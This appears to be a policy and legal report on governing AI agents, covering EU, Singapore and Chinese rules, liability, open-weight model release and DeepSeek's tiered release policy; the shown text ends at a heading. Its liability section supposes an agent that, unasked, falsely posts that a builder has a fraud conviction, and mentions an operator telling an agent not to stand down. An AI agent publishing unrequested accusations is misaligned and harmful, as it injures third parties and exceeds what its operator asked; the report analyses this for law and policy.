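The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the largest model developers for models with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet those duties. A developer that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the law, and one that doesn't must show compliance another way. When Gardhouse and colleagues were writing, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

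The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The last two cover much of the misuse described in this report. Developers must test the model with the kinds of tools and software that would turn it into an agent, not just by asking it questions. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, involve independent evaluators, and hold back the model if they find the risk unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a comparatively thorough and adaptable response to agents that perform unreliably, but doubt that tests can predict how an agent will behave over weeks of work.

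The assessment these duties require before release is the last chance to prevent the harm for every later user, because nobody can recall published weights. One developer's decision could affect millions of agents, including those run by people who have never heard of the AI Act. Regulators can also inspect a few dozen companies far more easily than a few million homes.

Several of the safeguards the Code suggests, such as restricting who may use a model and widening access in stages, work only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Developers of open-weight models can't use these, so they must rely on built-in safeguards or not publish. The Code also lets developers choose the measures they consider appropriate, so two of them could reach different conclusions about similar models. The Code's duties don't apply to models below the threshold, though such models may be good enough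 to write a convincing scam.

The Act can apply to a developer outside the EU that makes its model available there. The AI Office can demand information, require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines. These powers should work well against a company with European customers and offices, but they are weaker against a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free and earns nothing in the EU. The Office could still try to have the model removed from repositories, which would stop some new downloads.

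### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is non-binding advice for organisations that deploy agents. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down choice of priority sectors.

It has four parts. First, an organisation should assess an agent's risks in advance and limit its tools, data access and independence accordingly. Second, it should name the people who are accountable and decide which actions need a person's approval. Third, it should build in technical controls, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. Fourth, it should tell users what the agent can do and train them where necessary. Each agent should also have an identity linked to a person or department, so that the organisation can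 tell who is responsible for its actions.

This corresponds closely to the controls a harness can provide, and avoids some of the problems with the AI Act. The organisation considers the agent's actual tools and permissions, so nobody has to decide whether a general-purpose agent belongs to one of eight categories. The authority can also revise the advice without passing a law. An honest small company might well learn more from this advice than from the European legislation, which is several hundred pages long.

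Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also advises organisations on OpenClaw itself. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, it advises them to explain to staff what the agent may do and when a person's approval is needed. It also warns them to check for themselves whether variants such as NanoClaw meet their security needs, and refers them to an official case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly. On 17 June 2026 the agency added guidance on securing agents to its wider advice on AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026).

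Voluntary advice works only if people want to follow it. A company may have good reasons to, since its customers could complain and a court could ask whether it took reasonable care. A private person who downloads OpenClaw is unlikely to read a governance framework, and a fraudster would have no reason to follow one.

### Can an authority find and stop one person's agent?

Suppose the translator's neighbour runs an agent at home on an open-weight model and uses it to send false payment reminders. None of the three regimes has a register where an authority could look up the agent. The EU database is for high-risk systems, and China's registration platform is still a proposal. Unless the authority already suspects the neighbour, it will learn of the agent only through the agent's actions, usually because a victim or a bank complains.

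China is best placed to identify the person running an agent after a complaint. Its law requires phone companies, internet providers and messaging platforms to verify their customers' identities, so an account that an agent uses should be traceable to a person. The authorities can then order the platform to close the account, or they can send the police to the person's home. A criminal can still use a borrowed or stolen account. Tracing fraud this way also has a serious drawback, because the same system lets the state identify someone who uses an agent to publish criticism of it.

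In the EU, the AI Act would help little. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, enter business premises without notice and, in some circumstances, inspect source code. They can also have internet companies restrict access to the interface through which people reach an AI system. These powers are strong against a business or a hosted model, but they were designed for products on a market, and the neighbour sells no product, has no business premises and contacts no model provider. The police would instead investigate the case as an ordinary fraud and ask the platform and the bank for their records. The Digital Services Act also sets rules for official orders that require online services to act against illegal content or supply information about a user.

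Singapore's binding powers likewise come from a law that isn't about AI agents. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023, the authorities can order an online service to block content or restrict an account, and order a person to stop communicating certain material. For scams and malicious hacking, they can act on suspicion before anyone has lost money. These powers apply whether a person or an agent wrote the message, so the authorities needn't prove that an agent was involved.

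| | China | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document on agents | Opinions and practice guides, not binding in themselves | AI Act, binding but aimed mostly at companies | Voluntary framework |
| Finding the neighbour | Accounts linked to verified identities | Records from platforms and banks in a criminal investigation | Records from platforms and banks in a criminal investigation |
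| Stopping the agent's accounts | Orders to platforms | Orders to platforms, mainly under other laws | Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act |
| Stopping the program itself | Seizing the computer | Seizing the computer | Seizing the computer |

There is little enforcement to judge these regimes by, and there seems to be no publicly known case of an authority using rules on AI agents to stop a private person's agent. China's most forceful step concerned ownership. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that in April 2026 China blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. In September 2025, Singapore's police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta to do more against scammers impersonating officials on Facebook or face a fine of up to S$1 million.

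The EU has also used other laws so far. After X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026. The June 2026 amendments to the AI Act then added a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent. The AI Office has been able to fine model developers only since 2 August 2026, and most duties on high-risk systems have not started, so the lack of cases under the Act doesn't show how strictly the EU will enforce it.

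## Who is liable when such an agent does harm?

Authorities usually hear of a home agent only when a victim complains, and a victim may want compensation more than an investigation. Liability law determines who has to pay, and the prospect of paying should also make people more careful. The Trump administration prefers liability law to new rules. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build.

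Suppose a retired man runs OpenClaw at home with a hosted model. He tells it to recover a £500 deposit from a local builder, and he installs a free skill for consumer complaints, with advice to make a dispute public if the trader doesn't reply. The builder thinks she owes him nothing and ignores the agent's messages. The agent then falsely writes on a public blog that she has a conviction for fraud, and she loses a £40,000 contract because of the post. The man never asked for the accusation and learns of it a week later.

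### The operator

The builder's obvious claim is for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) notes that OpenClaw closely fits the traditional legal pattern of agency, in which someone delegates a goal, leaves the method to the agent and bears the consequences. But the program isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so the builder has to sue a human or a company.

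What she must prove against the operator depends on the country. In Canada, she would have to show that the words were defamatory, referred to her and reached at least one other person, but not that anyone was careless or meant harm. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) discusses a case like Scott Shambaugh's and suggests that an operator might count as a publisher for giving an agent certain objectives or failing to install safeguards, both of which the retired man did.

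In the United States, a private person suing for defamation must normally prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The builder could point out that the man installed a skill without reading it, let the agent post without his approval and didn't check on it for a week. The man could answer that he used the program as it came. MJ Rathbun's operator would have a weaker defence, because the operator told the agent not to stand down and left it running for six days after the post.

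She might also argue that the man should answer for his agent as an employer answers for an employee, even if he was careful himself. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so this rule doesn't apply directly. A court could borrow it, but Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that applying it naively could backfire. A principal's liability often depends on how much control they have over the agent, so operators could escape liability by not controlling their agents.

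Strict liability would make the operator pay for the harm no matter how careful they had been. Courts apply it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives, because some danger remains even when they take every precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises a similar concern about agents, that negligence may be an inadequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. But American courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, and many people now run agents.

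### The harness's authors

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A harness that lets an agent publish accusations without approval arguably has a defective design. US law has not settled when software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would settle this for AI by letting injured people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary.

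The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

The builder would still probably get nothing from the OpenClaw Foundation under the directive. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals explain that supply by a non-profit normally isn't commercial. Corporate donations complicate the question but probably don't make a free download commercial. The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, so a lost contract wouldn't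 qualify. If the agent had wiped a neighbour's family photographs, the type of harm would qualify, but the exclusion for free software would still apply.

A company that builds free software into a commercial product gets no such protection. A firm that sold OpenClaw preinstalled on a small computer could be liable for a defect in the harness, even though the volunteers who wrote the code would not be.

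The disclaimer in the MIT licence doesn't bind the builder, who never accepted it. Where the directive applies, a manufacturer also can't exclude liability to an injured person by contract. The authors' better defences are that they owed the builder no duty of care and that the operator's choices, not their code, caused the harm.

### The skill's author

The skill's author encouraged agents to publicise disputes, which makes a false accusation more likely. If the author did so maliciously, the builder would have a strong claim against them. If the author was only careless, the builder would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the author owed a duty to strangers.

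It is unclear whether a skill is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide after some readers picked poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from a physical product, though it suggested that software might be different. A skill is also written advice, but a program acts on it instead of a human reader.

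The law firm Baker Botts (2026) reports that a Cisco scan of 31,000 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them. As such findings become more widely known, it will be harder for an operator to argue that installing a skill without reading it was reasonable. The builder could then blame the operator for the skill author's mistake, which would help the builder if the author is known only by a pseudonym on ClawHub.

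### The model's provider

The provider usually has the most money. The builder could argue that the provider should have trained the model not to invent convictions, or filtered out accusations of crime against named people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. But Google showed those summaries on its own pages, whereas the provider in the builder's case sent text to a private computer, where a separate program posted it on a blog.

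If the operator had used an open-weight model, the provider could not have seen or stopped the post. The builder could still criticise how the developer trained the model, but someone else might have retrained it since. The directive's exclusion for free software might not protect a company such as DeepSeek, which gives away weights and sells access to the same models. A court would have to decide whether the company released the free weights as part of its business.

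| Defendant | The builder's best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | He set the goal and let the agent publish without approval | She may have to prove carelessness, and he may have little money |
| Harness's authors | Publishing without approval was an unsafe default | The software was free, and EU product liability doesn't cover lost contracts |
| Skill's author | The skill encouraged public accusations | The author may be untraceable, and advice may not be a product |
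| Model's provider | Better training or filters would have prevented the accusation | Other people's software and choices came between the model and the post |

### What courts have decided

There seems to be no reported judgment on who must pay when a privately run agent defames someone unprompted. The nearest cases involve chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Reingold and colleagues think courts could extend that reasoning to defamation and refuse to treat an AI tool as separate from the company behind it. In 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The builder's case is stronger because her customers believed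 the post and saw no warning.

Courts have tested product liability only at a preliminary stage. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed over a Character.AI chatbot and a teenager's death, but the parties settled. The August 2026 ruling for Perplexity concerned an agent, but under an anti-hacking law. The court reasoned that the agent was the user's tool, which would help the builder against the operator but hurt her against the companies.

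### Three proposals

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the builder's case, this points first to the model's provider, which could test the model and pay damages, and then to the operator, who could have required approval. The volunteers might have been able to change the default but couldn't pay £40,000. Kolt would also borrow the rule that a principal is liable for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent. That rule normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether this limit suits software that behaves unpredictably. But Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards.

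*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) deals with laws that depend on what someone knew or intended. If the builder were the mayor, American law would require her to prove that the defendant knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Nobody knew about the accusation, so her claim would probably fail. Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. They argue that the law protects honest mistakes by human speakers so that people aren't afraid to speak, but a program has no such fear. This argument is persuasive for a company's chatbot, but less so for an operator who uses an agent to publish sincere political criticism, since the operator may well be afraid to speak.

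They would also treat cases where an AI agent prompts a model as a matter of defective products. In the builder's case, the harness assembled the prompt, so this approach would suggest that the volunteers who wrote the harness are liable.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with identification. "Thin" identity links an action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can reward or punish the agent that made the decision. Counting agents is difficult because they can copy themselves, call on other models and disappear. If the retired man's agent had given the research to five copies of itself, used a second company's model for the draft and then deleted the copies, it would be hard to identify "the agent" that defamed the builder. That hardly matters for compensation, as long as all of them can be traced to the retired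 man.

The article's solution is an "A-corp", a registered company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every legally valid action would carry its digital certificate. An AI manager could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If the retired man's agent had posted under such a certificate, the builder could have looked up the A-corp and sued it. But its owner would normally have limited liability, meaning he could lose only what he had put in, unless he was at fault himself or a court set the limit aside. If the A-corp had only £200, it would hardly be worth suing.

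Arbel and colleagues argue that an A-corp's managers would avoid harm because damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals. This may work for an agent that runs a business, but the retired man's agent uses his computer and his subscription, so a fine would cost him money without necessarily changing the agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues also concede that voluntary registration would fail, partly because victims often never chose to deal with the agent. They would eventually require agents and the businesses they deal with to use the registration system. This would be hardest to enforce on a blog that accepts anonymous posts.

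Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that companies, temples and other non-human legal persons have always acted through humans whom the law can find, question and replace. An A-corp has a human owner but no human manager, so its success would depend on what courts could make the owner do.

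### Crime with and without intent

If the retired man had ordered the agent to invent the conviction and demand money for removing it, he would have committed blackmail, and using software would be no defence. Fraud through an agent is also already a crime. But the police still have to find the operator, and prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. The best evidence may be a typed instruction or a log that the operator can delete from their own computer. The operator can also claim that the agent acted by itself. Payments into their account would make that hard to believe, but there would be no such payments if the agent only published a malicious blog post.

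If the operator didn't intend the harm, there may be no crime, because the main American hacking law requires intent. Stanciuc reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, yet leave nobody liable. The warning goes too far for civil claims, since the builder could still sue for negligence, but prosecutors do face this problem.

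In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. For civil claims, this approach could work much like the presumption that Ayres and Balkin suggest. Using it to justify prison sentences would be dangerous, because the operator would be punished for an intention that only the software had.

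Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill to fill the gap for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. According to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. A careless hobbyist who knew nothing might therefore escape the liability that a careless developer would face. The bill would not help the builder, because that case involved no hacking.

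### Does the threat of a lawsuit deter anyone?

A threat of damages makes an operator careful only to the extent that he expects to pay:

expected payment = chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × what the operator can pay, up to the amount of the harm

Suppose requiring approval for every post would cost the retired man £200 a year in lost time, and would cut the yearly chance of a defamation that does £40,000 of harm from 2% to 0.2%. That would prevent £720 of expected harm a year, so he should require approval. But if only one victim in five can bring a successful claim, and he has £10,000 to lose, the approvals save him only 1.8% × 20% × £10,000, or £36 a year, so a purely self-interested operator wouldn't require them. Higher damages wouldn't change this, because he can't pay more than £10,000.

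The chance of success could easily be lower than one in five. To sue an anonymous operator in the US, a victim typically sues "John Doe" and asks a court to order the blog's host to identify the account holder. To protect anonymous speech, courts often require evidence for the claim first, and the account may lead only to a false name. Shambaugh has called for operator liability together with rules on tracing owners, and he is right to link them. If the operator lives abroad, the victim may win at home but collect nothing. American courts, for example, generally refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment that gave speech less protection than American law would.

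### Who else could pay?

Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when the operator has no money, as it does with drivers. An insurer would pay the builder and could offer lower premiums to operators who require approvals. It would also have a commercial reason to learn which safeguards work. But the requirement would be harder to enforce than it is for cars, because an agent on a laptop has no number plate for police to check. Insurers also lack good data on such agents and usually refuse to cover deliberate harm. Some are moving away from AI risks altogether. In January 2026, standard optional clauses that exclude generative AI became available for American business policies.

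A compensation fund would reach more victims, because it would pay the builder even if nobody found the operator. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could take a small levy from hosted-model subscriptions. At £1 a year, a million subscriptions would cover 25 losses the size of the builder's each year. However, honest subscribers would pay for harm done by strangers, some of whom use open-weight models and contribute nothing. The fund would also need strict rules of proof to keep out false claims, and it would do little to deter harm.

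Lawmakers could also make developers liable. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, also has a liability clause. Developers of hosted models can afford to pay, improve their safeguards and spread the cost across their customers, but an open-weight developer abroad may be as hard to sue as an anonymous operator.

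The main objection to such liability is that it would end volunteer software. Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project, and few people would publish one if they could lose their house over a stranger's misuse. This is a strong argument against strict liability for unpaid developers of harnesses and skills. The EU's exclusion for non-commercial software addresses this objection but leaves some victims with nobody to sue except the operator. The argument is weaker against liability for companies that sell access to models, though volunteers could still suffer indirectly. A provider that had to pay for every false accusation by an OpenClaw agent might refuse to serve any harness but its own. Operators would then have to abandon OpenClaw or run it on an open-weight model, where no provider can filter what the agent writes.

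## Should the release of highly capable open-weight models be restricted?

An operator who loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, so controls on hosted models can only block uses that the best open-weight model can't support. A developer who has trained a very capable model can keep the weights private, share them with a few people or publish them. Because nobody can recall published weights, some people want the developer or a government to apply a test before release. Others think restricting release would do more harm than the models would.

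### Four positions

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that publishing the weights of some future models could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. It recommends that developers assess those risks first and, if they are too high, pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. A licensing law would make this a legal duty and require developers to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine.

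Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, propose that developers be allowed to release models in proportion to the safety they can demonstrate, instead of having to choose between open and closed. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a risk threshold but was useful to science, vetted researchers could download it, much as approved researchers can now use medical data from UK Biobank. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox that never exposes the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds, because formal standards bodies move too slowly. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

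The best argument that supporters of common thresholds make is a comparison from 2025. Anthropic judged that its hosted model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to find out whether it was.

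The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American companies should publish more weights. It notes that developers who want a downloadable model increasingly start with a Chinese one, partly because American releases are occasional and unpredictable. It proposes giving the leading American labs a safe harbour they want from antitrust law, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to copy a better one. In exchange, labs that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect a lab from lawsuits over what people did with the weights.

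Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and much of the American government's work. The comparison is only partly sound. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that openness generally makes software more secure because many people review the code, whereas open weights let users remove a model's safeguards.

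Others accept release but would put the controls elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, because the model often lacks information about how its output will be used. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Supporters of this approach would rely on measures such as chip controls, customer checks at cloud companies and payment holds at banks.

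These positions overlap, since the Manhattan Institute and Özcan and colleagues both want independent tests. They differ mainly over what to do when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. A licence would keep the weights private until the developer persuades the authority, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would have the developer publish them and leave other people to deal with the consequences.

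### What one more release adds

Opponents of restriction often say that a new model can do little that people couldn't already do with existing ones. The technical term for what it adds is marginal risk. It can be written as

marginal risk = H(A + m) − H(A)

where H is the expected harm, A is everything already available (including older models, search engines and hosted models) and m is the new model. Suppose fraudsters with existing tools cheat 1,000 people a month, and would cheat 1,050 with a new model. Even if they used the new model for all 1,050 frauds, its release would add only 50 victims a month. If another developer was going to publish an equally good model five months later, the release would add 250 victims in total.

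*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst should first identify a specific threat, establish how bad it is without open models, and examine the existing defences. The analyst should then assess the evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state any uncertainties and assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies that the team checked against this list had skipped several steps. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

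Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody from harms that other models already make possible. But it can mislead if every developer uses it in turn, because small increases add up. If ten successive releases each increased fraud by 5%, 1,000 victims a month would become about 1,630, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. A sensible policy would therefore also limit the total increase in risk.

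*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy, requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. A thief has little reason to steal anything weaker. Each new open release therefore raises the capability level at which other companies guard their weights.

### A gap of four to seven months

The marginal risk depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute of 4 to 7 months for hacking. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed by any particular amount.

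Both sides can use the British estimate. Supporters of open release can argue that a newly published model does roughly what some hosted model could do last spring, so software companies have already had several months to use the hosted model to find and fix their own weaknesses. In their view, a ban would only delay the release and would deny defenders a model they could run privately on their own systems.

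A supporter of restriction can reply that the gap between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones is the only time society has to prepare. In June 2026, the American government considered Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 sensitive enough to require a licence before any foreigner could use them. If those models were among the best at hacking, and the gap stayed the same, anyone could expect to download a comparable model between October 2026 and January 2027. Few governments can write a law that quickly, and many hospitals and small firms take longer to update their computers. A rule that lengthened the gap to a year would give them more time, even if it didn't permanently keep such models from being released.

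The argument for restriction is stronger when a capability appears suddenly, because defenders have less time to adapt than they would if open models improved gradually. If hosted models go from failing at a type of attack to succeeding nearly every time within a few months, the first open model to match them could add a great deal of risk at once.

The estimate covers hacking by the leading models, so it is of little use for judging most of the fraud described earlier, for which a small model may already be good enough.

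### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides which models to release. The company says it will continue to publish weights, but it now approves hosted service and downloadable weights separately, so it may approve a model for use on its own website but not for download.

DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. To illustrate the difference between the first two questions, DeepSeek notes that a model may be able to deceive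 people without being inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests without its server-side filters. The company then compares the model with the best downloadable model and the best closed models available to customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face the strictest rules in one area.

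| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but weaker than the best closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

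A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. For L2, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. The evaluators also record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. DeepSeek has therefore acknowledged the problem of many small additions to risk, but it has not said how large the total may become.

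### One imaginary model

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. The scores are hypothetical, and DeepSeek actually relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Heron | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 66 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
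| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 38 | L1 |

DeepSeek might approve Heron for its website, where filters can block requests for scam scripts and staff can close accounts. Because Heron reached L3 in manipulation, evaluators would have to show that it was safely below the red line even without filters before DeepSeek released the weights. If they couldn't, DeepSeek could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removing it would be difficult because people can easily retrain a downloaded model and persuasion closely resembles ordinary good writing.

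Suppose DeepSeek holds Heron back, and three months later a rival publishes an open model that scores 70 for cyberattacks and 83 for manipulation. Heron is now weaker than the best open model in all four areas, so it falls to L1 in all four, and DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary evaluation without asking the committee.

This follows from marginal risk, and it makes sense for one company, since few people would be safer if DeepSeek kept Heron private after the rival's release. But the policy constrains DeepSeek only when it would be first. If every developer adopted the same policy, they might all hold back, but as soon as one did not, the others could follow. The protection such policies give therefore depends on the least cautious capable developer.

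The stricter levels would probably not have applied to DeepSeek's own recent model, V4 Pro 0813, either. Concordia AI found the model weaker than the best open-weight models in every risk area tested, which suggests a rating of L1 in each.

DeepSeek also judges the safety of its own models. 刘 reports that its ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. These are useful precautions, but everyone on the committee works for a company that benefits from popular releases. DeepSeek has promised to explain its reasons in a statement with each model, but it has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders can repeat the tests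 once the weights are public and embarrass the company if it was wrong, but by then they can't prevent the release.

Some of the listed safeguards are weak. 程 reports that DeepSeek includes licence and acceptable-use terms among its measures for open weights, but the company releases most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence. Stricter terms might not help much. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

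Even so, DeepSeek's policy is better than none. It forces the company to consider what a stranger could do with the bare weights and leaves a written record that a regulator could later demand. The obvious next step is for someone outside the company to decide the level.

### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

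A regulator could block a hosted model at any time, but could block an open-weight model only before its weights are published. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so of the three it suits open weights best and would also restrict them most. An official could reasonably approve a hosted model for a trial period, but approval of an open-weight model would be permanent.

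Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could publish a model that fell short of good practice unless the regulator noticed and blocked it in time. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a dangerous model while its weights were still private. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the British estimate held for that long, people could by then download models much more capable than the best hosted models of December 2026.

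Any of these laws would also have to define which models it covers. A definition based on training compute would miss a small model distilled from a large one. A definition based on test results would cover that model, but developers wouldn't know whether the law applied until they had built and tested their model, so a university group might spend a year on a model it wasn't allowed to publish.

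### Export controls

The June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was an export control, and Anthropic could comply by switching off both hosted models. The same requirement would be much harsher for an open-weight developer. Foreigners can download anything posted publicly, so a ban on exporting the weights without a licence would in practice be a ban on publishing them. A repository could check each user's passport, but a single approved user could post a copy elsewhere.

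American export rules generally don't apply to technology and software that is freely available to the public. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, along with closed models weaker than the best open ones. As a result, a company needed a licence to send controlled weights privately to one customer in a restricted country but could have published them worldwide without one. The government could change the exemption by regulation, but it would then face a constitutional challenge.

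An earlier case shows how hard it can be to control files after they are published. In May 2013 the State Department used export rules to make a Texas group, Defense Distributed, take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. People had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times, and copies remained available on other websites. Model weights are much larger, but file-sharing networks can handle them.

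The controls on buying and renting chips described earlier are the obvious chokepoints of the kind Khawam recommends. They may slow the training of the next foreign model or stop an extortion group from running hundreds of agents at once, but they won't stop someone from running a single agent at home.

### Are model weights speech?

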